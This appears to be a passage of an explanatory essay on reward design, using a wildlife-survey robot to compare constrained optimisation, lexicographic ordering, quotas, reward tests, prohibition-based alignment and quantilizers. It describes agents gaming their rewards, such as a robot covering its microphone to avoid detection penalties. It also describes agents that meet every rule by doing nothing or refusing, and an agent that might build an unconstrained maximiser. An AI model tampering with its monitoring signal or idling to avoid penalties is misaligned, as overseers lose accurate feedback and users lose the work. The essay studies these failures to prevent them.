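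Hao's reward penalised the arm for taking time and subtracted only 0.2 for each step it spent passing through a pillar, so without a further safety term the arm passed within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars on average. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 3 centimetres to 5.5, the arm's rate of reaching the target without a collision fell from 92.5 to 9.5 per cent. Raising the collision penalty helped little. With the wider pillars, the rate was 8.8 per cent at a penalty of 5 and 18.0 per cent at a penalty of 10.

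A penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar worked much better. The arm kept a distance of 47.9 millimetres and succeeded in 89.4 per cent of trials with the widest pillars, although its path was about 19 per cent longer. Hao did not make this penalty potential-based, because it was meant to change the best route. But when Hao doubled its weight, 3 of 10 training runs never learned to reach the target.

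## Detection as a limit, and tests of the reward

A fixed penalty requires the designer to decide how many photographs one detection is worth. Some designers can't decide that but do know how often the animals may notice the robot, perhaps because a permit for the site sets a maximum. They can set that maximum as a constraint and let training find the penalty. Strict priorities and quotas are other ways to give the agent a reason to do its task. Whichever method the designer chooses, they can check with a few calculations before training whether the reward favours useful work.

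### Maximising photographs within a limit

A constrained Markov decision process, as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines it, adds one or more costs to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with a limit on each. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected costs stay within the limits. If n(a) is the number of usable photographs at option a and p(a) is the chance of detection there, the survey robot's problem is to

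maximise Σ π(a)n(a) subject to Σ π(a)p(a) ≤ d,

where d is the highest acceptable detection rate.

The usual algorithm sets a price λ on detection and adjusts it during training:

1. Train the policy to maximise photographs minus λ times detections.
2. Measure the policy's detection rate.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (detection rate − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η controls how fast the price moves.
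4. Repeat.

The price rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls while it stays below. The table gives the best policy for five limits.

| Limit d | Best policy | Photographs | Price λ | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ridge | 5 | 200 or more | 5 |
| 0.01 | reeds and ridge equally | 7 | 200 | 6.9 |
| 0.02 | reeds | 9 | 1.14 to 200 | 8.8 |
| 0.05 | reeds, with 3.4% clearing | 9.03 | 1.14 | 8.53 |
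| 0.9 | clearing | 10 | 1.14 or less | 1 |

With a limit of 0.01, the robot can go to the reeds on only half its outings. This limit corresponds to a penalty of 200, at which the robot earns the same in the reeds as on the ridge. Always going to the reeds would stay under a limit of 0.05, so with that limit the robot visits the clearing about once in 29 outings. The corresponding penalty is about 1.14, at which the robot earns the same in the clearing as in the reeds.

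The robot therefore gets detected as often as the limit allows whenever more detections bring more photographs. Over 100 outings, the occasional trips to the clearing add about 3.4 photographs and three detections. A designer who would give up ten photographs to avoid one detection is worse off, but the constrained problem doesn't penalize detections below the limit. One remedy is to keep an ordinary penalty for each detection in the objective as well as the limit. Under the 0.05 limit, any penalty between 1.14 and 200 photographs would keep the robot in the reeds.

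Agents in experiments also tend to use up what they are allowed. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, trained simulated robots to reach goals while keeping a safety cost below 25 per episode. On two navigation tasks, five existing methods ended with average costs between 21.3 and 27.3. When the researchers lowered the limit to 5 on one of these tasks, the averages fell to between 2.9 and 7.3. At the limit of 25, the standard deviations on the two tasks were about 22 to 26, so a method could meet the limit on average and still break it in many episodes.

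### When a limit is better than a price

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that training should impose a requirement as a limit rather than a penalty. A penalty sets how much reward makes up for a violation, and the designer learns what level of compliance it produces only after a full training run. Lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, while raising a stated limit from 0.01 to 0.02 is a visible decision that someone can question.

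Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalties with an adjustable penalty on a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalties and as step sizes for the adjustable one. None of the fixed penalties came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. Accuracy at the target was 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the nearest fixed penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed penalty, so the experiment mainly shows that the step size is easier to choose.

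For the survey robot, no fixed penalty for detection makes an even mix of reeds and ridge the single best choice. At a penalty of 200, every mix of the two earns the same reward, and at any other penalty, either the reeds or the ridge earns more.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a preference better than a limit does, because a limit draws a sharp line where the designer may not have one. A designer who considers a detection as bad as losing ten photographs has a preference and should set the penalty to match, whereas one whose permit allows one disturbance in 100 outings has a requirement.

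### Prices that do not settle

The even mix is hard to learn because no price makes it better than every other policy. Suppose the limit is 0.01, the step size is 100 and the robot always learns the best policy for the current price. At a price of 0 the robot goes to the clearing, and the price jumps to 89. The robot then goes to the reeds, where the price rises by 1 per round and reaches 200 after 111 rounds. From then on the robot alternates between the reeds and the ridge. In the long run it averages seven photographs and a detection rate of 1 per cent, as the even mix would. But if training stops in a round when the robot prefers the reeds, the trained robot will be detected at twice the permitted rate.

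Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen in general. Under their assumptions, an agent that keeps adjusting the weights on its limits meets those limits over time and comes close to the best possible reward, but it may not settle on a good policy. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. Choosing evenly between the available moves solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that the agent learns to do so.

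The proposed solution makes the penalty weight an input to the policy and keeps updating the weight after training. In the field, the survey robot would then go to the reeds when the weight was low and to the ridge when it was high.

In practice, the penalty weight can also overshoot. Liu and colleagues explain that once a policy meets its limit, the weight falls, the reward dominates the updates again, and the policy may cross back over the limit. On a simulated running task, one common method ended with the constrained quantity averaging 195 against a limit of 25, with very large variation.

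Several recent methods try to reduce these swings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes updates to the penalty weight that also respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Liu and colleagues add a second pressure towards safety. If their algorithm predicts that an action will break the limit, it samples nearby actions and pulls the policy towards a safer one. The weight on this pull can grow but never shrink, so the pull does not fade when the policy becomes safe. Average costs on the two navigation tasks fell to between 9.6 and 14.4, with rewards close to those of the older methods.

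Another approach gives each state its own penalty, so that a risky move could be penalized more near the animals than far away. But *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a network trained to set these penalties can set them too high for safe places close to dangerous ones. If the reeds lay beside the stream, the robot might avoid them because of the stream's penalty.

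### Limits on rare events

It is hard to measure whether a robot is meeting a low detection limit. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent of visits, but the animals in the reeds notice the robot on 2 per cent. Over 100 visits, there is about a 40 per cent chance that they notice it at most once. The measured rate would then be 1 per cent or less, and the algorithm would lower the penalty for detection or leave it unchanged, even though the true rate is twice the limit.

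Tangri and Calliess (2026) analyse this difficulty in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. They limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a level ℓ, instead of limiting the average cost. If an algorithm records only whether each episode exceeded ℓ, its estimate of this probability becomes noisier relative to the probability itself as violations become rarer. In three simulated tasks with a 2 per cent limit, a standard method trained this way settled at violation rates of 3.0, 6.0 and 4.1 per cent.

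Their own method, Canary, uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost. Whenever μ is below ℓ, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that

P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / [σ² + (ℓ − μ)²].

Canary keeps this upper bound below the limit, so it can learn from episodes with moderate costs as well as from the rare bad ones. Its violation rates on the three tasks were 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 per cent, but it earned less reward than the standard method on all of them. On a navigation task, its average reward was 4.0, compared with 12.1 for the standard method.

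Tangri and Calliess point out that Canary's estimates stay stable only if the share of episodes with any cost is larger than the permitted violation rate. A survey robot that keeps to its limit cannot meet this condition, because its only outings with a cost are those with a detection. In the reeds, the cost is 1 on 2 per cent of outings and 0 on the rest, so μ is 0.02 and σ² is 0.0196. With ℓ = 1, the bound is exactly 0.02, the same as the detection rate. The method would need a graded signal, such as how close the robot came to the animals or how often they looked up.

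Some limits can apply to every action. Pham and colleagues, whose robot arm froze under a heavy collision penalty, built a layer that replaces each proposed movement with the nearest one that satisfies a set of formulas, so the arm can explore without violating them. This works for joint limits and known obstacles, but the survey robot's designer has no formula for which movements the animals will notice.

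### Putting one goal strictly first

A designer can avoid setting a weight or a limit by ranking the goals. Under a strict, or lexicographic, ordering, the second goal matters only among policies that tie on the first, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match.

If avoiding detection takes priority over photographs, as Ameloot suggested, the robot goes to the ridge, but only as long as the ridge carries no risk. If photographs take priority, the robot goes to the clearing, where it gets one more photograph than it would in the reeds and is detected nine times in ten. The robot never chooses the reeds under either ordering, because they are best on neither measure.

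A tolerance makes the ordering more useful. If the designer treats all detection rates up to 0.02 as equally good and then ranks places by photographs, the reeds rank first. But this result is fragile if the robot must pick a single place. If the true rate in the reeds were 0.021, the robot would switch to the ridge and take four fewer photographs per outing. A constrained policy that can mix places would still send the robot to the reeds on 95 per cent of outings and average 8.8 photographs.

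### Quotas and deadlines

Penalties can also replace a reward if they cover failures at the task. Suppose the robot loses one point for being detected and another for bringing back too few photographs. The table gives its average score for different quotas, assuming that the number of photographs from each place never varies.

| Quota | Clearing | Stream | Reeds | Ridge | Charger | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
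| none | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | ridge and charger |
| at least 1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.02 | 0 | −1 | ridge |
| at least 8 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.02 | −1 | −1 | reeds |
| at least 10 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.02 | −1 | −1 | clearing |
| at least 12 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −1.02 | −1 | −1 | ridge and charger |

Penalizing an outing with no photographs rules out the charger but leaves the ridge ahead of the reeds. Any quota from six to nine makes the reeds best. With a quota of ten, the robot goes to the clearing. If no place can meet the quota, every option gets the same penalty, which restores the original tie. The size of the quota matters much more than that of the penalty for missing it. With a quota of eight, any penalty above 0.02 puts the reeds ahead of the ridge.

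A deadline works the same way. In Ameloot's grid task, an agent must reach a target before its time runs out. When it arrives, a new target appears and the clock restarts. A missed deadline is the aversive signal, so an agent that waits forever gets punished. The agent observes the direction and distance to the target and the time left. It can wait or move in eight directions, but diagonal moves are unpredictable and may take it along only one of the two axes.

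Ameloot proves that a successful strategy exists if every target is closer than the time limit, counting distance in horizontal and vertical steps. The agent can ignore the diagonals and always step towards the target along one axis. Each step reduces both the distance and the remaining time by one, so the distance stays smaller than the time and the agent arrives before the deadline. The same argument applies to the next target, which is also close enough. Because A-learning never deletes a strategy, it preserves this one.

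The deadline does not teach the agent to be quick. If the target is five steps away and the limit is 20, the agent can wander for a dozen steps and still avoid punishment. A tighter deadline leaves less room for wandering, but if it is shorter than some journeys, the agent will be punished on those journeys whatever it does. To set a deadline, as with a photograph quota, the designer must know roughly what good performance looks like.

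A-learning would also handle the survey robot's quota of eight badly, because it deletes an option after one bad outcome. It would delete the ridge and the charger for missing the quota, and the other three options after their first detections. Averaging the penalties avoids this problem.

### Tests before training

Before training an agent, the designer can test any of these rewards by scoring a few hand-picked policies, starting with doing nothing and then the behaviour that training is supposed to produce. If doing nothing scores higher, the reward needs changing. The detection-only reward fails this test because the charger scores higher than the reeds.

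A third test, from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, finds the level of risk at which the reward prefers staying put. The designer scores three trips: one that succeeds, one that fails and one that never starts. If a trip succeeds with probability s, setting out and staying put are equally good when

score for staying = s × score for success + (1 − s) × score for failure.

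Knox and colleagues applied this to nine published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a completed drive, a drive that ended in a crash halfway and a car that stayed parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash above staying parked. For the other two, they calculated how far the car would have to drive per crash for driving to score higher than staying parked. Even the stricter of the two would have favored driving if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

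These rewards fail in the opposite direction from the detection-only reward, under which staying at the charger scores higher than any outing that carries a risk. Suppose the robot earns a point per photograph and loses L points for a detection. A trip that yields nine photographs then beats staying put as long as the chance of detection is below 9/L, which is 90 per cent when L is 10 and 6 per cent when L is 150. The designer can also choose L from the highest acceptable risk. If nine photographs could justify at most a one-in-five chance of disturbing the animals, L should be 45, which is well within the range that makes the reeds best.

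A lenient penalty may help an unskilled agent, but Knox and colleagues argue that this is a reason to adjust the training, not the standard for acceptable driving. They suggest deciding on the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the agent improves.

### Tests during and after training

Once training starts, the designer needs a measure of task performance that the learning algorithm does not receive. For the survey robot, someone could count the photographs from a sample of outings. A falling count can be acceptable if the robot is giving up photographs to avoid many detections, so the useful figure is how many photographs it gives up for each detection it avoids. The table follows the robot that crosses off options one at a time.

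| Option crossed off | Photographs per outing | Detection rate | Photographs lost per detection avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 6.4 | 0.264 | |
| clearing | 5.5 | 0.105 | 5.7 |
| stream | 4.67 | 0.007 | 8.5 |
| reeds | 2.5 | 0 | 325 |

The designer is willing to give up ten photographs to avoid one detection, so the first two changes are worthwhile and the last is a very bad trade. The written reward increases with all three changes.

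If the robot does something unwanted, the designer has to find out whether the reward or the learning is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how to tell them apart in a world small enough to solve exactly. An agent on a five-by-five grid earns 10 points for reaching a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 for each earlier step. Two pits lie four steps from the start, and falling into one ends the episode. The agent normally loses 10 points for falling into a pit, but Jueng changed this penalty to a reward.

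The agent went to a pit in all ten training runs when a pit was worth 5 points, and did the same when it was worth 20. Jueng then computed the best policy for each version.

| Reward for a pit | Value of going to a pit | Best policy | Agent's behaviour | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 4.0 | goal, worth 6.38 | pit in 10 of 10 runs | poor exploration |
| 20 | 16.86 | pit | pit in 10 of 10 runs | wrong reward |

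The pit is the best destination only when its reward exceeds 7.774. Below that, the agent still falls in because the pits are nearer and end the episode before it can discover the goal. More exploration could fix this, but it would not change the best policy when the reward is above 7.774. Jueng admits to first mistaking the poor exploration for reward hacking.

The same check works for a survey robot that always goes to the ridge. Going to the ridge is optimal under the detection-only reward, so the problem is the reward. If the reward is photographs minus 10 for a detection, the best policy goes to the reeds and scores 8.8, while the robot scores 5, so the problem is the learning. When several policies are optimal, the designer should look at the worst of them. For the detection-only reward, the worst is staying at the charger.

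Most real problems are too large for anyone to compute the best policy. The designer can still program the desired behaviour by hand, or steer the robot through it, and compare its score under the written reward with the trained agent's. If the desired behaviour scores higher, the agent has not found the best policy. If it scores lower, the reward ranks the agent's behaviour above the desired one. Under the detection-only reward, the scores for the reeds and the ridge differ by only 0.02 per outing, so the comparison needs a few hundred outings or a good estimate of the risk.

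A designer who finds a fault may be tempted to adjust the reward until the agent behaves well. Eight of the research teams that Knox and colleagues contacted described how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had worked this way. The final reward may suit only one learning algorithm and one length of training, and produce different behaviour when either changes. Knox and colleagues would still let a designer revise the reward when an agent's behaviour reveals an outcome the reward should have measured. If the robot stays at the charger, for example, the designer has learned that the reward needs to include photographs.

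## Whether avoiding the bad options is enough

A designer might object that all of these repairs require too much. Nobody can write down everything people want from an agent, but some of the things it must not do are easy to state and check. On this view, if training rules out enough of them, an agent that has learned only what to avoid should still behave acceptably.

### The case for prohibitions

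Cheng (2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument, applied to language models, in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*. Cheng starts by observing that it is hard to say which of two answers is better, because the right amount of detail and what counts as concise or helpful depend on what the reader already knows. A single choice between two answers records very little of this. A model trained on many such choices may learn a simpler pattern that tends to win approval, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng cites studies in which people sometimes preferred flattering answers to correct ones, and argues that collecting more comparisons would not fix this.

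Faults are easier to identify than merits, because a reader can check whether an answer contradicts itself without a complete theory of good answers. Each prohibition removes some possible answers and never brings any back. Cheng claims that after enough prohibitions, any remaining answer is approximately acceptable. The model doesn't have to learn which answer is best, because its earlier training on large amounts of text already makes sensible answers likely.

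Cheng also appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one counterexample refutes a universal claim while no number of confirming cases proves it. The paper reports no new experiments and states its main claim informally. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture in negative rules.

The survey robot's designer has some reason to agree. A count of usable photographs leaves out a lot, such as whether the pictures show anything new, while a microphone can log alarm calls automatically. A useless robot is also a fairly small loss, at 8.8 photographs per outing compared with the reeds. If rewarding photographs carried a 1 per cent chance per outing of damage worth 1,000 photographs, the expected loss would be ten photographs per outing, and the designer would do better to leave the robot at its charger.

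### How many rules make a robot useful

An incomplete objective can still be worth writing down. The photograph count leaves out much of what the designer cares about, but it ranks the reeds first across a wide range of detection penalties.

Prohibitions can require the same difficult judgements as preferences. A rule that the animals must never notice the robot excludes the reeds, the designer's favourite place. A rule that allows places where they notice it at most one time in 20 keeps the reeds, but the designer has to weigh disturbance against photographs to choose that figure. Popper's asymmetry doesn't help here, because a single detection refutes the claim that the reeds are perfectly safe but not the claim that they are the best place to work.

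Rules for language models also depend on context. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a user who asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this are probably curious or worried about safety, so the model can answer. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas. The document suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message. The model should refuse some tasks even if only one of those people could do harm, but other tasks are fine even if most of the people mean harm. Deciding which tasks to refuse requires estimating the benefit as well as the harm.

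The robot can stay at the charger without breaking even a perfect rule against detection. The designer can forbid staying there, but the robot can then drive one metre and park. If the designer also forbids parking, it can drive in circles.

A real robot could do far more than five things. Suppose it has 1,000 routines that the animals never notice, of which ten yield photographs, and it picks one at random. If each new rule removes half of the remaining useless routines and none of the useful ones, ten rules give the robot at least a 90 per cent chance of doing something useful. If each rule removes only 1 per cent of the remaining useless routines, reaching that chance takes 676 rules. If the rules remove useful and useless routines at the same rate, the chance stays at 1 per cent no matter how many rules are added. A single rule against returning with fewer than eight usable photographs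 would remove every useless routine, but the designer would then be measuring how well the robot does its job.

Cheng can reply that the agent does not pick at random, because its earlier training favours sensible behaviour. Suppose a robot has copied an experienced photographer and goes to the clearing with probability 0.2, the stream 0.2, the reeds 0.4, the ridge 0.19 and the charger 0.01. If the designer forbids the clearing and the stream, and the other probabilities grow in proportion, the robot scores about 7.5 on the true objective. With the same two places forbidden, it scores 4.6 if it started with equal probabilities, and 1.7 if it started with probability 0.6 on the charger and 0.1 on each of the others. The reply therefore works when the agent already has good habits, but then the information about the job comes from those habits, and the designer must stop before further penalties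 drive the robot out of the reeds.

Prohibitions may also conflict once the designer uses them to make the robot useful. Cheng says that prohibitions don't conflict with one another, and Anthropic notes that a model can always comply with all of its absolute prohibitions by refusing. But rules that a robot can always satisfy by doing nothing can't make it do its task. If the designer also forbids doing nothing, the robot may be unable to satisfy every rule. For example, if fog hides the nest from the ridge, a robot that must bring back photographs and must never risk detection has no permitted option.

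The experiments that Cheng cites don't settle the matter either. The mathematics models that learned only from wrong answers also lost points for leaving an answer blank, so they couldn't avoid the penalty by not attempting the problem. Another cited method, KTO, learns from individual answers that people have labelled desirable or undesirable, so it uses positive as well as negative feedback. In a third experiment, a model that unlearned harmful material using 2 per cent of the usual computation matched ordinary training on safety, but a model can achieve safety by refusing to answer.

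Cheng proposes a test. If capability comes largely from knowing what not to write, more capable models should give shorter answers, make more distinct claims per word and agree less often with false statements. A model that refused every request would do well on length and agreement. It would do badly only on claims per word, which measures what an answer contains.

### Settling for good enough

A designer can stop short of finding the best option and still get a useful one. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that because people rarely know all their options or can work out every consequence, they set an aspiration level and search until they find an option that meets it. He called this satisficing.

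Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes a house seller who considers 15,000 dollars acceptable. The seller takes the first offer that reaches this price, without estimating what later buyers might pay. When several things matter, each can have its own threshold, and an option is satisfactory only if it meets them all. The survey robot's designer might require at least eight photographs and a detection rate of at most 5 per cent, which only the reeds satisfy. With the detection limit alone, the reeds, the ridge and the charger would all pass, and the robot would choose whichever it examined first.

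A chess player who lost a point for a defeat and scored 0 otherwise would have no reason to prefer a win to a draw. Cheng repeats the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that a grandmaster usually wins by not losing, while Simon's chess player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position. In two middle-game positions, this kind of search reduced about 10²⁴ possible lines of play to fewer than 100.

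Satisficing doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) says that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. Lowering aspirations in this way would help a designer who sets a quota too high. If no place can meet a quota of 12 photographs, the quota could drop by one after each failed search while the detection limit stays at 5 per cent. The quota would stop falling at nine, and the robot would go to the reeds.

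### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Simon was concerned with limits on knowledge and calculation. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later addressed the danger that a powerful agent will maximise a reward that leaves something out. Her 2016 workshop paper introduced agents called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary behaviours.

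The designer supplies a score for each option, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a trusted distribution γ, which gives each option a probability, such as how often a person doing the job would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the options by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their trusted probabilities add up to q, taking only part of the last one's probability if necessary. It then divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1.

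No option's probability can therefore exceed γ(a)/q. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, including one the designer has not thought of, multiplying by c(a) and adding over the options gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted behaviour.

A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted behaviour, and one that samples from the top hundredth has at most 100 times. No other method that keeps this guarantee for every possible cost achieves a higher expected score. Suppose the quantilizer samples from the top fraction q, and the trusted behaviour chooses option a with probability γ(a). If a method chose a with probability greater than γ(a)/q, a cost that fell only on a would break the guarantee. The method can therefore do no better than give the highest-scoring options the maximum probability allowed,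 as the quantilizer does.

Suppose the survey robot's trusted behaviour chooses each of the five places equally often, and its score counts photographs but leaves out detection.

| q | Photographs | Detection rate | Upper limit on detection rate | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 3.76 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.7 |
| 0.4 | 9.5 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 9.67 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 3.6 |
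| 0.2 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With q = 1 the robot copies the trusted behaviour, and with q = 0.2 it always goes to the clearing, as a robot that maximised photographs would. Moderate values of q do better than either, even though the score omits something the designer cares about. The robot still earns far less with them than the 8.8 it would earn in the reeds, so a designer who could write the true objective would not need to quantilize.

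### Why indifference has no such bound

A detection-only reward also leaves the agent with a set of options that all look good enough, but it doesn't limit how much more likely any of them can become. Suppose the trusted behaviour covers the microphone by accident on one outing in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 covers it on at most one outing in 400. A robot trained on the detection-only reward might learn to cover it every time, because a robot with a covered microphone is never punished.

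This outcome is not inevitable. Policy gradient learning tends to strengthen behaviours that are already common, so a rare one may die out if it earns the same reward as the others. A greedy learner could still choose it if it came early in the list of options. If every other place carried even a slight risk of detection, covering the microphone would be the only optimal policy. A penalty for unusual behaviour may not restore the bound. *When to use quantilization* notes that agents maximising a reward minus such a penalty also tend to settle on one action, which could be the one with the large hidden cost.

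Random choice gives some protection even without a model of ordinary behaviour. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays in one chosen at random. If 100 states have observed rewards of at least 0.9 and one of those observations is false, the agent's true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. An agent that always picks the state with the highest observed reward could get the false one every time. For the survey robot, choosing at random among places with no recorded alarms would reduce the harm from one broken microphone, but the charger would still be on the list because its record of no alarms is accurate.

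When every option has the same score, *When to use quantilization* recommends copying the trusted behaviour, because departing from it risks a hidden loss and gains nothing. That would be a sensible way to choose between the ridge and the charger. If the photographer in the earlier example went only to those two places, the robot would choose the ridge 19 times in 20.

### Where quantilizers fail

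The guarantee is only as good as the trusted behaviour, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a designer would get such behaviour. It also warns that a single setting controls both performance and risk, so a designer may be tempted to keep pushing it until the agent suddenly fails. In the table, the photograph count increases with each row, but the true score drops from 4.9 to 1 between q = 0.4 and q = 0.2. A designer who knew only the trusted detection rate could be sure of a true score of at least 4.7 at q = 0.8, but only 2.9 at q = 0.4.

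Repetition also weakens the bound. Suppose the animals abandon the nest if the robot goes to the clearing ten days in a row. Under the trusted behaviour, the chance of such a run in any ten days is about one in ten million. With q = 0.4, the robot goes to the clearing on half its outings, so the chance is one in 1,024, more than 9,500 times as high. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the damage in different rounds is independent. That assumption fails here because the damage depends on the whole run of visits.

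MIRI objects to satisficing because an agent that settles for good enough might build a maximiser, which can be a very effective way to reach a minimum standard. A quantilizer is less likely to build one if the trusted behaviour rarely includes doing so. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds a successor.

A quantilizer is not always the safest choice either. According to *When to use quantilization*, it offers the best guarantee when the score can hide unlimited losses but no gains. If the hidden losses have a known limit, simply maximising the score may guarantee more. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the trusted behaviour gives any guarantee. The paper says experiments are still needed to show whether realistic tasks suit quantilization.

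### Rules for the limits and another signal for the job

The two sides are closer than they first seem, because both combine prohibitions with positive goals. Cheng wants negative constraints to cover safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and positive preferences to cover the rest, partly to keep the wish to please users from distorting safety training. Constrained optimisation has the same structure, with a limit on detection and a separate reward for photographs.

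Anthropic divides the work similarly but gives rules a smaller share. Its constitution lists seven things Claude must never do, including helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and treats these prohibitions as a backstop in case other efforts fail. Askell and Carlsmith, the document's main authors, write that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. They favour rules where mistakes would be very serious. Elsewhere they prefer to train judgement, because rules often fail to cover a situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They also don't want Claude to refuse whenever it is in doubt.

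The survey robot can combine these ideas. A rule against detection rates above 5 per cent removes the clearing and the stream. Of the three remaining places, the reeds rank highest by photograph count, followed by the ridge and then the charger. If the designer trusts the count, the robot goes to the reeds and scores 8.8. If not, the robot can start with equal probabilities for the three places and quantilize with q = 0.5. It then goes to the reeds two-thirds of the time and the ridge one-third of the time, scoring about 7.5. The designer gives up 1.3 photographs per outing for a guarantee that no behaviour becomes more than twice as likely as it was in the trusted set.
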